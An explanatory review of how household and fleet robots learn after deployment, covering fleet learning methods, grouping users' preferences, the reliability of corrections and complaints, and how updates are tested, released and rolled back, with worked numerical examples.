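where Q is the predicted value of an action and λ sets how strongly values count. With λ = 0.1, an action worth 0.9 gains a factor of 20 over one worth 0.6. An action that the original policy would never take keeps a probability of zero, so the robot stays fairly close to what people showed it. The policy produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. Adjusting all the steps together is slow and unstable, so the method works out a separate correction for each.

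| Training method | Four long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger (copying successful runs and interventions) | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, offline stage only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, complete | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Most of the advantage came from the long tasks, since every method except plain copying already scored above 0.9 on each of the grocery tasks. The comparison may slightly disadvantage RECAP, because Wang and colleagues adapted it to learn eight tasks at once, whereas its inventors had fine-tuned it for one task at a time.

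The overall figure of 95% also combines two different measures. For groceries, it uses the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half a point if the robot needed a second try or did the step imperfectly. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot always finished but lost half a point on about one step in five, or that it failed outright on one step in eleven. In the second case, if failures were independent, the robot would complete a seven-step task only about half the time.

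### Using failures to choose what to practise

Learning While Deploying still needs operators who can take over. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) presents Collective Experience Learning, which needs such experts only at the beginning, to bring the policy to a basic level. After that, the robots work by themselves, while operators mark each run as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The policy learns to copy only the successful runs, and the failures determine which parts of those runs it trains on most.

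Suppose a robot fumbles a charger while packing a phone into its box. The system takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the failed run. It searches the successful runs of the whole fleet for similar stretches, allowing for differences in speed, and keeps the ten closest matches. It extends each by a second in both directions, so that the policy also learns how the successful robot got into and out of the situation. Then it raises the priority of the movements in those stretches:

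new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the movement that lies inside a match

When the robots fail at the same point three times in a row, a movement that starts with a priority of 1 and lies fully inside a match each time rises to 3.3, while one that starts at 1 and never matches falls to 0.68. Training uses movements in proportion to their priority, so it then uses the first about five times as often as the second. The extra priority fades once the robots stop failing at that point.

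The researchers tested the resulting policies on two robots that had contributed no data. They ran 120 trials per task, which is too few to reveal rare failures.

| Task | Robots used in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting the phone away | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
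| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Failures at arranging flowers fell only from two to one, which could easily be chance. The improvements on the other tasks are much larger. The robots also averaged 16.7 percentage points higher than six people who did the same tasks by remote control, so a policy that only copied those people would probably have done worse.

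Choosing what to practise mattered as much as having the data. With 16 robots packaging phones, the full method reached 86.7%. When the researchers turned off the search for matches and let the policy copy all its successes equally, its performance fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

Fleet size mattered too. With only eight robots, the policies for assembling stools and packaging phones got worse. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect a wide enough variety of successes to match its failures. This seems plausible, since the method can't teach a recovery that no robot has managed. But each robot worked for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety and how much from quantity.

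The three-second window is another limitation. If a robot hit the dog's bowl because it chose a bad route, the search will find successful runs that look like the last moments before the collision. The policy will then be trained to get past bowls when it should be trained to choose a better route.

Running the fleet took a lot of work. On the day of the 96-robot run, the robots completed 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch, and operators had to label the results and reset the scenes. Thirty faults interrupted 22 of the robots. Because the system restarted each robot separately while the others carried on, the fleet lost only 1.3% of its total working time to faults.

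### Doing the task and pleasing the owner

Raters, trained evaluators and operators judged whether these robots had completed tasks that researchers set. By that standard, a run that leaves the laundry basket on the floor is a success even when the woman with the injured knee wants it on the table. Collective Experience Learning would add that run to the ones the policy copies, and the robot would get better at leaving the basket where she doesn't want it.

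She could take over and move the basket to the table herself, but the learning systems treat an intervention as correcting a mistake. Sirius would give her movement extra weight and ignore what the robot did in the two seconds before it. RECAP would mark her movement as good for any robot given the same instruction in a similar scene, including robots in other people's homes.

The training signal also favors certain ways of working. RECAP deducts a point for every step a task takes, so its robots learn to work quickly. In Learning While Deploying, robots finished the long tasks almost 24 seconds faster on average than robots trained to copy demonstrations. A café would welcome the speed, but a family with a sleeping baby might prefer a slower, quieter robot.

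These methods can nevertheless learn *how* a task should be done if somebody includes that in the definition of success. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. They laid the shirt out in a way that often led the original policy to get this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, without new demonstrations or corrections.

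The methods can learn a preference, but they need somebody to state it. The maker would have to find out that people care about collars, and the fleet would then fold every owner's shirts the same way. Owners could instead label the robot's work themselves, even hours later and from another place. Their labels would reflect what they want but would also contradict one another.

### When households disagree

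In a hypothetical group of 100 households with the same robot, 60 want it to work fast and set its speed to 0.6 m/s, while 40 want it quiet and set it to 0.2 m/s. If the maker trains one policy to match the average setting, every robot drives at 0.44 m/s, which is too slow for the 60 and too loud for the 40.

Learning one reward function from everybody's choices creates a different problem. If each household always picks the version it prefers, the fast robot wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a reward lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Although this lead is small, a robot that maximises reward will choose the faster option every time. The sixty households that prefer speed get what they want, but the other forty households' answers have no effect on what the robot does.

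*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it is difficult to train a separate policy for each household instead. One person rarely provides enough feedback to train a policy well, and the maker has to check every policy before people use it. Its example is powered leg exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices that require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Few companies could afford to do that separately for each wearer.

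Their method, PREC, aims for something in between. It sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and learns one representative reward function for each group. The maker chooses the number of groups.

First, a network learns how the robot moves by predicting how each action will change the robot's state. It trains on recordings from all users but not on their opinions, so careless answers can't distort this step. Then each user labels short clips of the robot as good or bad. PREC starts with a rough reward function for each group and calculates how well each one explains a user's labels. Suppose a user labels three clips, and the "quiet" reward function gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.50. The "fast" one gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she belongs in the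 quiet group is 89%.

After assigning everyone, PREC retrains each group's reward function on its members' labels and then assigns everyone again, for eight rounds in total. Labels from people outside the group count at only 5% of the normal weight. Without them, if a group briefly shrank to two or three members, its reward function could fit their labeling mistakes. Kim and colleagues prove that these rounds never lower the score the procedure is designed to raise, though this doesn't guarantee that it finds the best grouping. Finally, the system trains one policy for each reward function.

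The team tested PREC on 30 simulated users and four simple simulated bodies that run, hop or walk. Each user was a formula that scored clips on a weighted mix of three qualities, such as saving energy, staying upright and keeping a regular gait, and labelled a clip good if its score was above 0.5. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips, depending on the body. PREC's lead over the best rival method in finding groups was larger when there were more groups. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separated groups, PREC scored 0.54 to the rival's 0.27 with five groups, and 0.64 to 0.62 with two.

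Kim and colleagues then measured users' satisfaction with the policies by the average across all users, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. With three or five groups, PREC was at or near the top on most of these measures and generally beat both a single shared policy and separate policies for each user. These results largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human error.

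Whether groups beat individual policies depends on how much feedback each person gives. On the hopping robot, PREC did much better than individual policies when each user labelled 10 to 50 clips. With 500 labels per user, individual policies had the highest average satisfaction and geometric mean. If it takes ten seconds to watch and judge a clip, 50 labels take about eight minutes and 500 take 83. Some owners might spend that long on an exoskeleton they wear every day, but few would for a vacuum cleaner. Even with enough labels, the maker of the 100 household robots would have to test 100 policies instead of three, and retest them all after each update.

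Grouping users still leaves some of them badly served. On a four-legged robot called Ant, satisfaction averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30% of users. All the tests used simulated robots and users, and each user had one fixed set of preferences. A real household may include a father who wants the floor cleaned before dinner and a grandmother who can't stand the noise. If they share an account, their labels could put the household in a group that suits neither of them.

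When users change their minds, grouping them might work better than giving each one an individual policy. A household that has a baby, for example, can move from the fast group to the quiet one, whose policy the maker has already tested. The simulated users never changed their minds, so the experiments don't show how many new labels PREC would need to move someone to a different group.

The approach works best for a few large trade-offs, such as speed against noise. Ten independent yes-or-no preferences, such as whether the basket goes on the floor or the table, allow 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to have a separate policy for each. A maker could use groups for the large trade-offs and handle the other preferences with rules or settings stored in each home.

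Settings also matter for people whose wishes are rare. A blind owner may want her robot to make enough noise that she can always hear where it is. If only one household in a hundred wants this, PREC probably won't form a group for it. It will put her with the people whose labels are most like hers, and their robots may be nearly silent.

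## How reliable is the feedback that users give?

Sorting households by their labels works only if people label accurately, and the other ways of learning from users also depend on accurate feedback. A robot that learns from corrections usually relies on people to step in when it is about to make a mistake and to leave it alone otherwise.

### When do people step in?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this assumption with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could grab the arm and guide it at any time. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. The team also varied how easy it was to tell which hole the arm was heading for. Within each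 half, ten people saw short, efficient paths, ten saw paths that made the target obvious early on, and ten saw paths that first headed for the wrong holes. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but it followed a script and everyone got the full bonus.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it late. When the paths were efficient or easy to read, people stopped the competent robot with about 15% of its path left on average, and the incompetent one with less than 5% left. They failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, against 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest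 that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Making the movements easier to read had no significant effect on how often people missed mistakes or corrected needlessly.

A maker that treats silence as approval needs to know what share of uncorrected attempts were failures. Wang and colleagues report 7.1% for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one, and advise more caution about silence when the robot is competent. These figures don't fit their other results. The competent robot had 16 planned failures per person, and people missed 2.8% of them, which is less than one failure among about 44 uncorrected attempts, or 1%. The incompetent robot had 48 planned failures per person, and people missed about five among 21 uncorrected attempts, or 26%. Silence therefore seems to be good evidence of success for a competent robot but poor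 evidence for an incompetent one.

The same calculation gives the opposite result for corrections. Fewer than one in a hundred corrections of the incompetent robot were unnecessary, compared with almost one in four for the competent robot. People varied so much in how often they made unnecessary corrections that a few of them may have made most of these corrections.

An unnecessary correction does less damage than a missed one, because the person still guides the arm to the right hole. The researchers therefore advise designers to accept some unnecessary corrections in exchange for fewer missed ones. When a robot is incompetent, they recommend that it learn mainly from the movement the person made and give less weight to its own path before the correction, which the person may have tolerated without liking. They also suggest that a competent robot could make occasional harmless mistakes on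 purpose, so that people interrupt it less. That seems unwise, since their results imply that people would then miss more of its real mistakes.

Late corrections are also less informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same kind of task, many of whom waited until the movement was nearly over. Knowing when a person stepped in and the direction of their first push helped to predict which hole they were aiming for. When the researchers included the corrections made latest in the movement, adding the timing made the predictions worse. The place where people let go of the arm showed the goal almost exactly, regardless of when they stepped in.

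### When people misjudge their own instructions

People can also be wrong about instructions they have thought through. In an earlier experiment, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020, *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a factory transport robot on a map. The rules covered roads, slow zones and areas to avoid, and each person drew 21 on average. The system then showed each person up to 20 pairs of routes, with each route's travel time and the rules it would break, and learned from their choices how much each rule mattered.

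All but one participant accepted at least one route that broke their own rules, and the robot's performance, measured by travel time, improved by 14% on average. Almost half wanted to change the rules directly while the system was learning, but they could only choose between routes. The participants had failed to foresee what their rules would do, whereas the injured woman's wishes had changed. Some were frustrated at having to pick between two bad routes. Others turned down a route that broke one major and one minor rule, and the system had no way to learn that they would have accepted breaking the minor one.

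Feedback also depends on what people think the robot already knows. A robot that has learned where to stack plates but not how high to carry them may ask about height by showing one movement that stacks the plates and one that doesn't. The person watching then concludes that it still doesn't know where to stack them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) presents a method that chooses questions based on both how much the robot will learn from the answer and how well the question shows what it has learned so far.

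In one of their tests, ten people taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop as soon as they thought it was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The robot typically knew enough after two to four questions. People stopped after about six when they got the revealing questions, but answered all twelve when the questions were chosen only to inform the robot. In another task, the team secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who got the revealing questions noticed. Those who got the other questions were unsure about everything, including the preferences the robot had learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a newer paper, the robot explains which features it lacks before it asks for another demonstration.

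People can even believe that a robot is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots. In some of the experiments, the robot never learned anything, but its scripted gaze and responses convinced people that it did, so they exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it. An owner who spends weeks correcting a household robot that doesn't learn will probably give up, and the maker may assume she stopped because she was satisfied.

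### Who never reports

Wilson, Robb and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Coffees*, describe users who left without complaining. They put a robot barista in the bistro of an over-50s housing complex in Stockton, England, and offered residents a free coffee every day. In five weeks it served 44 coffees to 32 people, and at least 23 never came back for a second. Only five residents gave exit interviews. Two described leaving without a coffee, one because the robot couldn't hear them and the other because they took the cup away too early.

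The robot asked for feedback on a tablet while the coffee was brewing, so anyone it couldn't hear would not have reached the questions. Many who did found the text too small or were not used to touchscreens, and the bistro staff had to help people with poor sight. According to the staff, residents who couldn't follow the robot often said "oh it doesn't matter" and left.

People who keep a faulty robot often deal with the fault themselves. In *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, caregivers of people with dementia described having to "baby-sit" a robot that got stuck on rugs and failed to dock. If the woman with the dog put the water bowl on a shelf every night instead of writing to the maker, the collisions would stop, but the robot would get no better at seeing bowls in the dark.

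A robot might learn from such workarounds. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way to correct a robot by changing the scene as well as by pushing the arm. That makes sense when someone moves a laptop out of the arm's way during a task. But families move things all day for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot, and it would learn many false lessons if it treated every moved object as a correction.

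Other users stop using their robots altogether. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked people why they refused or abandoned them. *Machine Learning and Social Robotics for Detecting Early Signs of Dementia* (2017) summarises the main reasons for stopping as a lack of enjoyment and of perceived usefulness, neither of which most people would think to report as a fault.

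Usage records show that someone has stopped but not why. In *Co-STAR* (2026), nine people had a robot at home for a week to lead mental exercises for dementia. Two lost interest and stopped using it. Another couldn't make the swiping motion that unlocked the tablet, and a fourth was keen but put her visiting grandchildren first. All of these look like missed sessions in a log. Returns are a poor guide too, because people keep robots for reasons other than usefulness. *The robot that stayed* examines how attachment and symbolic meaning led families to keep a retired social robot.

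Some people affected by a robot have no way to report on it. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) notes that older adults are usually the people a care robot is meant to help but don't always operate it. In *The Impact of Telepresence Robots on Family Caregivers and Residents*, relatives steered video-call robots around care homes, and residents couldn't start a call themselves. One resident said she felt helpless when the robot moved towards her while she was sitting, and a rating from the relative steering it would not have revealed this.

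Researchers can also miss users' own views. *Health Care Professionals' Experiences Regarding Facilitators of and Barriers to Sustained Use* reports that use of Ivy, a robot for people with intellectual disabilities, had ended in 7 of 19 cases, but its evidence comes from interviews with staff. Children do give opinions, though often about something other than how well the robot does its job. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), one child called the robot a member of the family and went to hug it, while navigation failures frustrated five of the families in the study.

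A maker could reach more of these people by printing a contact number on the robot, which visitors without an account could use, and by letting people complain aloud. The bistro staff suggested that the robot barista ask its questions aloud, but it would then have needed to hear the answers, and it had trouble hearing people at lunchtime.

### How a complaint rate falls when nothing improves

Suppose a maker has sold 1,000 robots, 800 to tidy homes and 200 to cluttered ones. Each robot does 30 runs a month. The robots hit something in 1% of runs in tidy homes and 10% in cluttered ones, and owners report one collision in ten. By June, 150 of the cluttered homes have stopped using their robots.

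| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy homes using the robot | 800 | 800 |
| Cluttered homes using the robot | 200 | 50 |
| Runs per month | 30,000 | 25,500 |
| Collisions | 840 | 390 |
| Complaints | 84 | 39 |
| Complaints per 1,000 runs | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Complaints have fallen by more than half, although the robot is as clumsy as before. Dividing complaints by the number of runs doesn't correct for this, because the homes where the robot did worst are no longer counted. If the maker released an update in March, it could easily credit the update with the drop in complaints.

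One safeguard is to follow the same homes over time. Among the 850 households still using their robots, complaints haven't fallen. Another is to count abandonment as an outcome and ask why people stopped. If the maker phones 30 of the 150 households that stopped, chosen at random, and 24 blame collisions, then collisions were probably the reason for about 120 of the 150. The calls take staff time, and the maker has to record how often people use their robots, which some owners won't want.

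### Tired answers and false ones

Asking users more often also has drawbacks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend limiting prompts and notifications, and warn that care staff may disable a system whose alerts add to their mental load. One question about the laundry basket every 12 weeks would be little trouble, but a robot that checked 50 preferences that often would ask about four questions a week, in addition to the maker's surveys. The owners who kept answering would probably be the most patient or enthusiastic ones, so extra questions could make the sample less representative.

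Questions that reveal what the robot has learned are a good defence against unreliable feedback because they let people stop early. In Habibian and colleagues' tests, the robot learned about as well with these questions as without them. An "I don't know" button saves people from guessing but yields fewer usable answers.

Honest users can also give false answers. Four of the 31 people in Wilde and colleagues' experiment gave answers that no weighting of their rules could explain. A model that allows for mistakes handles such answers better but usually needs more questions, which can again tire users. For physical corrections, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald describe an existing method that gives a correction less weight when the robot's current model explains it badly. If a coffee robot has no feature for laptops and its owner pushes it around one, this method would keep the robot from learning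 the wrong lesson, but it would also lead the robot to ignore a sincere correction.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to stop. Suppose 520 households want a fast robot and 480 want a quiet one, and the maker follows the majority. Somebody with 50 fake accounts can reverse the result. If the maker allows one vote per robot, and a robot costs $20,000, the same attack costs $1 million. But that rule excludes visitors and care-home residents, whom the maker already hears from too little, and it gives a whole family only one vote.

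Using the median of people's settings instead of the average limits how much one liar can change the result. If 20 owners set a speed of 0.4 m/s and a prankster enters 10, the average rises to 0.86 while the median stays at 0.4. An honest owner with an unusual need, such as the blind woman who wants her robot to be noisy, has just as little effect on the median.

The maker could also check each complaint against the robot's log and reject those without a matching event. But this check would have rejected the report about the dog's bowl if the robot's sensors had missed the collision. It seems wiser to filter reports strictly before using them for training and loosely before sending them to a human investigator. A false report wastes an hour of the investigator's time, but a true one that the maker discards may concern a danger to a child.

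### What can a maker infer?

A correction is better evidence of what the person wants than of whether the robot was making a mistake. An owner who interrupts a usually reliable robot once may have acted too soon, but if twenty owners interrupt it at the same point in the same task, something is probably wrong with the robot, or at least with how its movement looks to people.

The meaning of a rating depends on the question and on who is left to answer it. Lee, Yun and Park (2024), in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, gave talking dolls to 41 people. Six returned theirs within a week. After four months, 24 people kept the doll and 11 gave it back. The 24 rated its usability 4.7 out of 5 and the 11 rated it 4.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their overall evaluations, which covered how much they used and liked the doll,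 were 4.6 and 2.4. A maker that asked only about usability would have had little warning that people were about to give up the doll. One that surveyed only the keepers would have reported an overall score of 4.6, but the average across both groups was 3.9, and even that excludes the six who quit in the first week.

Ratings can also depend on when users give them and who is present. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) followed people living with 70 robots. Participants' evaluations fell at first and later rose, so a score from the second week can't be compared directly with one from the fifth month. In *Living with a robot at home*, Hung, Case and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 people straight after demonstrating a delivery robot to them, and warn that the researchers' presence may have influenced the answers.

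Xu, Ung and colleagues found in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) that chatbots learned more from feedback on which part had failed than from good-or-bad ratings. The same was true of the coding agents that repaired robot programs.

A complaint can establish that a problem exists but not how common it is. If robots log 200 hard collisions and owners report ten, the maker knows that each report represents about twenty collisions. It can't make this comparison for faults that the robots don't detect. Ranking problems by the number of complaints also favours people who find it easy to complain.

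A lack of complaints is stronger evidence that a robot is working well when users who have problems are likely to report them. Suppose one household in ten has a certain fault. If 90% of affected households would report it within a month, a month without a report lowers the chance that a given household has the fault from 10% to about 1%. If only 20% would report it, the chance falls only to about 8%.

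## How is an update tested, released and reversed?

After confirming a fault, a maker must fix it without breaking something else. Retraining the robot on dark images of the dog's bowl might end the collisions but make the robot worse at loading the dishwasher, because one network does both jobs with the same *parameters*, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training on bowls changes these numbers in whatever way helps with bowls, and the new data contains no dishwasher examples that would show whether that skill got worse. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills through new training *catastrophic forgetting*.

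Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* Separate policies, each trained on one of five tasks, averaged 86.9 points out of 100. A single policy that learned the five tasks one after another averaged 31.4, with 85 on the last task but 20 on the first and 0 on the second. The usual remedy, *experience replay*, mixes saved recordings of old tasks into the training for new ones, and it raised the average to 97.2. Saving 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent forgetting if training used them often. When only one training batch in twenty came from old tasks, scores on those tasks still fell by about 21 points.

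Large pretrained models need less replay than small ones, according to simulations in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). When replaying 2% of the old data, the large models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on earlier tasks, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Without replay, even the large models forgot most of what they had learned. A little retraining restored the skills, so the large models had apparently kept much of the underlying knowledge.

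Replay protects a skill mainly in the conditions that the recordings show. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a series of tasks with replay, and its success on old tasks barely changed in the original scenes. When they tested it in scenes with different lighting, camera angles, robot starting positions and other details, learning later tasks had cut success on earlier ones by an average of 16 to 48 percentage points, depending on the set of tasks. Success often fell to almost nothing after one or two more tasks. A maker that tested the update only in its own laboratory would have missed these losses.

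### Adapting without losing too much

A robot that never changes keeps its old skills but falls behind its household, and one that changes readily can lose them. The lifelong goal that Nguyen and colleagues set for a self-evolving robot balances these risks. In symbols, its updates should make V as large as possible:

V = E[ Σ_τ γ^τ ( Σ_t u_t − ρ_plas D − ρ_stab R ) ], with every state s_τ inside S_safe

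τ counts the updates, and t counts the moments of action between them. u_t is the robot's usefulness at each moment. D is the penalty for changing faster than anyone can check, and R is the penalty for lost competence. The weights ρ_plas and ρ_stab set how much these penalties matter. γ makes later periods count for less, and E is the average over possible futures.

An update that teaches the robot to handle baby bottles might add 10 points of usefulness before the next update. It also changes a lot that engineers haven't checked (D = 4) and makes the robot slightly worse at folding clothes (R = 3). With both weights at 1, the balance is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, so the update is worthwhile. If ρ_stab, the weight on R, is 3, the balance is 10 − 4 − 9 = −3 and the robot shouldn't be updated. Nguyen and colleagues treat the weights as a continuing decision because some forgetting is useful. For example,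 a robot with a new hand should discard the old hand's calibration.

Unlike the rest of the formula, the last part allows no gain in usefulness to compensate for leaving the set of safe states, S_safe. This matters for skills a robot rarely needs. If an update makes the robot faster at washing dishes but less likely to stop for a child, the average loss of competence may look small. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a protected list of safety-critical skills on which no update may perform worse than the previous version. They know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule.

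Safety rules can also fail by being too easy to satisfy. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a filter to block dangerous movements by simulated robots. On five of six tasks, it removed at least 98% of the violations the team provoked. But the robots completed no tasks, because the team had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace and the filter was cancelling nearly every movement. The original evaluation had counted violations but not whether the robots finished their tasks.

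### From old cases to the whole fleet

Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by testing and releasing it in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical order: tests on scenarios kept out of training, stress tests in simulation, a silent trial alongside the current software, a limited release, and a full release only after engineers have tested monitoring and rollback.

It is easiest to start with old cases. Engineers can rerun every fault they have fixed, including the bowl in the dark room, and ordinary jobs that the robot used to do well. Ruiz and colleagues' results are a reason to vary the light, the camera and the starting position each time. Engineers should also reword the instructions, which is the idea behind the benchmark in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026). They should keep some cases secret, too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement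 in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) recommend a final test whose results never feed back into the updates under assessment. Otherwise the maker may select versions that suit the test.

A more basic limit is that replaying a day recorded in a home can't show how the robot's own actions would have changed what it saw next, as *Learning to Live* (2026) points out. If the new policy turns left where the old one turned right, the recording has no images of the route on the left.

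A simulator can supply those images, but it relies on models of both the room and the robot's body. If it models a healthy right arm, the robot with the weakened one might pass the test and then drop a basket at home. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of an update according to how uncertain the model is. For example, after a repair shop replaces a gripper, the robot could make only a small correction to its grasp at first. It would check the result over a few attempts and allow larger changes as its predictions improved.

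In the silent trial, or *shadow mode*, the old policy controls the robot in a real home while the software records what the new one would have done. Engineers can then look for places where the two differ, such as the approach to the bowl. This doesn't show whether the new route would have worked, so the update eventually has to control physical robots, preferably ones that supplied none of the training data.

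*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* describes Robo-COP, a robot system that tries each new policy during normal work and keeps the old one as a fallback. It checks overall success, the skills the update was meant to improve, and skills gained in earlier updates. In simulation, it rejected 5 of 12 candidates. Its success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher than the same system's with a frozen policy, while retraining on a fixed schedule without checks gained only 1.0 point. Part of this difference may come from Robo-COP's better choice of when to train. But on three of the four tasks where Robo-COP rejected its first candidate, retraining on the fixed schedule without checks did worse than not retraining.

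On real robots, Robo-COP tested each candidate over ten trials. If the old policy succeeds 40% of the time and the rule is simply that a new one must succeed in at least four of ten trials, a policy with a true success rate of 20% would pass about 12% of the time. A policy as good as the old one would fail about 38% of the time. Robo-COP's rule allows some tolerance and examines individual skills, but ten trials is still a small sample. The sample was also small in a test where the researchers forced an update that the system had declined to make. Successes fell from eight in 20 trials to four in 20, which could be chance.

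More trials help, but a strict gate also blocks harmless updates. Qin and colleagues ran 30 simulated episodes with each candidate update and 30 with the current version, and rejected any candidate whose average reward was more than 10% lower. The gate blocked all twelve updates that they had deliberately damaged, but they had made the damage large enough that this result was almost certain. It also blocked 22.5% of the undamaged updates. Some of these may have been worse than the current version, because ordinary training can also go wrong.

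After these tests, the maker can send the update to a few homes, which engineers call a *canary release*. These should include old and new hardware, bare floors and rugs, and homes with pets, and the maker should compare each group with similar robots still on the old version. Otherwise, the fleet average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 90 robots in a fleet of 100 have a new gripper and 10 have an old one, all with a 90% success rate. If an update raises the first group to 95% and lowers the second to 60%, the fleet average still rises to 91.5%, even though ten households are worse off. Methods for this stage are new. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) presents one for robots, but it has so far been tested only on a single simulated arm, and it leaves coordinating a whole fleet to later work.

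Monitoring continues as the release widens. Qin and colleagues tested an automatic monitor that restored the old version whenever performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It raised no false alarms and caught nine of the twelve damaged updates. The three it missed all came from the same training run, where the drops in performance stayed just within the 15% limit. By design, such a monitor misses any smaller drop, including one that an owner might notice every day.

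*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that reads the test results and recommends releasing the update, holding it, rolling it back or collecting more data. The software records the reasons for its recommendation and names the version to return to, but a human operator has to confirm the decision. This division of labour seems sensible, because a maker that waits for a crisis to find out which old version was safe will lose time.

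### What a rollback can undo

Rollback restores only the software. It doesn't undo physical damage, such as a broken glass, and it may not even restore the old performance. Qin and colleagues note that an earlier version's competence depends on surroundings that may have changed since its training. For example, if the family has moved the sofa since the update, the earlier policy will have to work in a room layout it wasn't trained on.

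The robot's notes need correcting after a rollback, as they do after any policy change. Advice that Robo-COP recorded while a candidate policy was failing could steer the robot away from the old policy, so the system marks that advice as unverified and the robot can test it again. A household robot should also store its owner's preferences separately from the policy, so that a rollback can't erase her latest instruction about the laundry basket.

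Engineers can restore a saved copy of a whole network as easily as they can remove a small module, but modules let them undo one change and keep the others. For example, a maker might retrain the whole network in March to avoid bowls, in April to hold bottles and in May to walk more quietly. If the bottle training turns out to be dangerous, restoring the March version also removes the quieter walk. With three separate modules, engineers could remove only the one for bottles.

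The *low-rank adapter* is a common kind of module. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. The adapter leaves them all unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of a 1,000 × 8 table of numbers and an 8 × 1,000 table. Training adjusts only these 16,000 numbers, and deleting them returns the layer exactly to its earlier state.

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Humanoid Motion Learning*, used adapters to teach a humanoid six kinds of movement in turn, including walking, jumping and dancing. Each new kind got its own part of the network while the earlier parts stayed frozen, so the robot could not forget the earlier movements. But each new part starts as a copy of the most similar earlier one and also receives signals from earlier parts, so removing an old skill could damage later skills that depend on it. A robot with many such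 parts also needs a reliable way to choose among them, because if it picks the wrong one when loading the dishwasher, the owner will see the same failure as if it had forgotten how.

### How many trials are enough?

If a robot fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect record:

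p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

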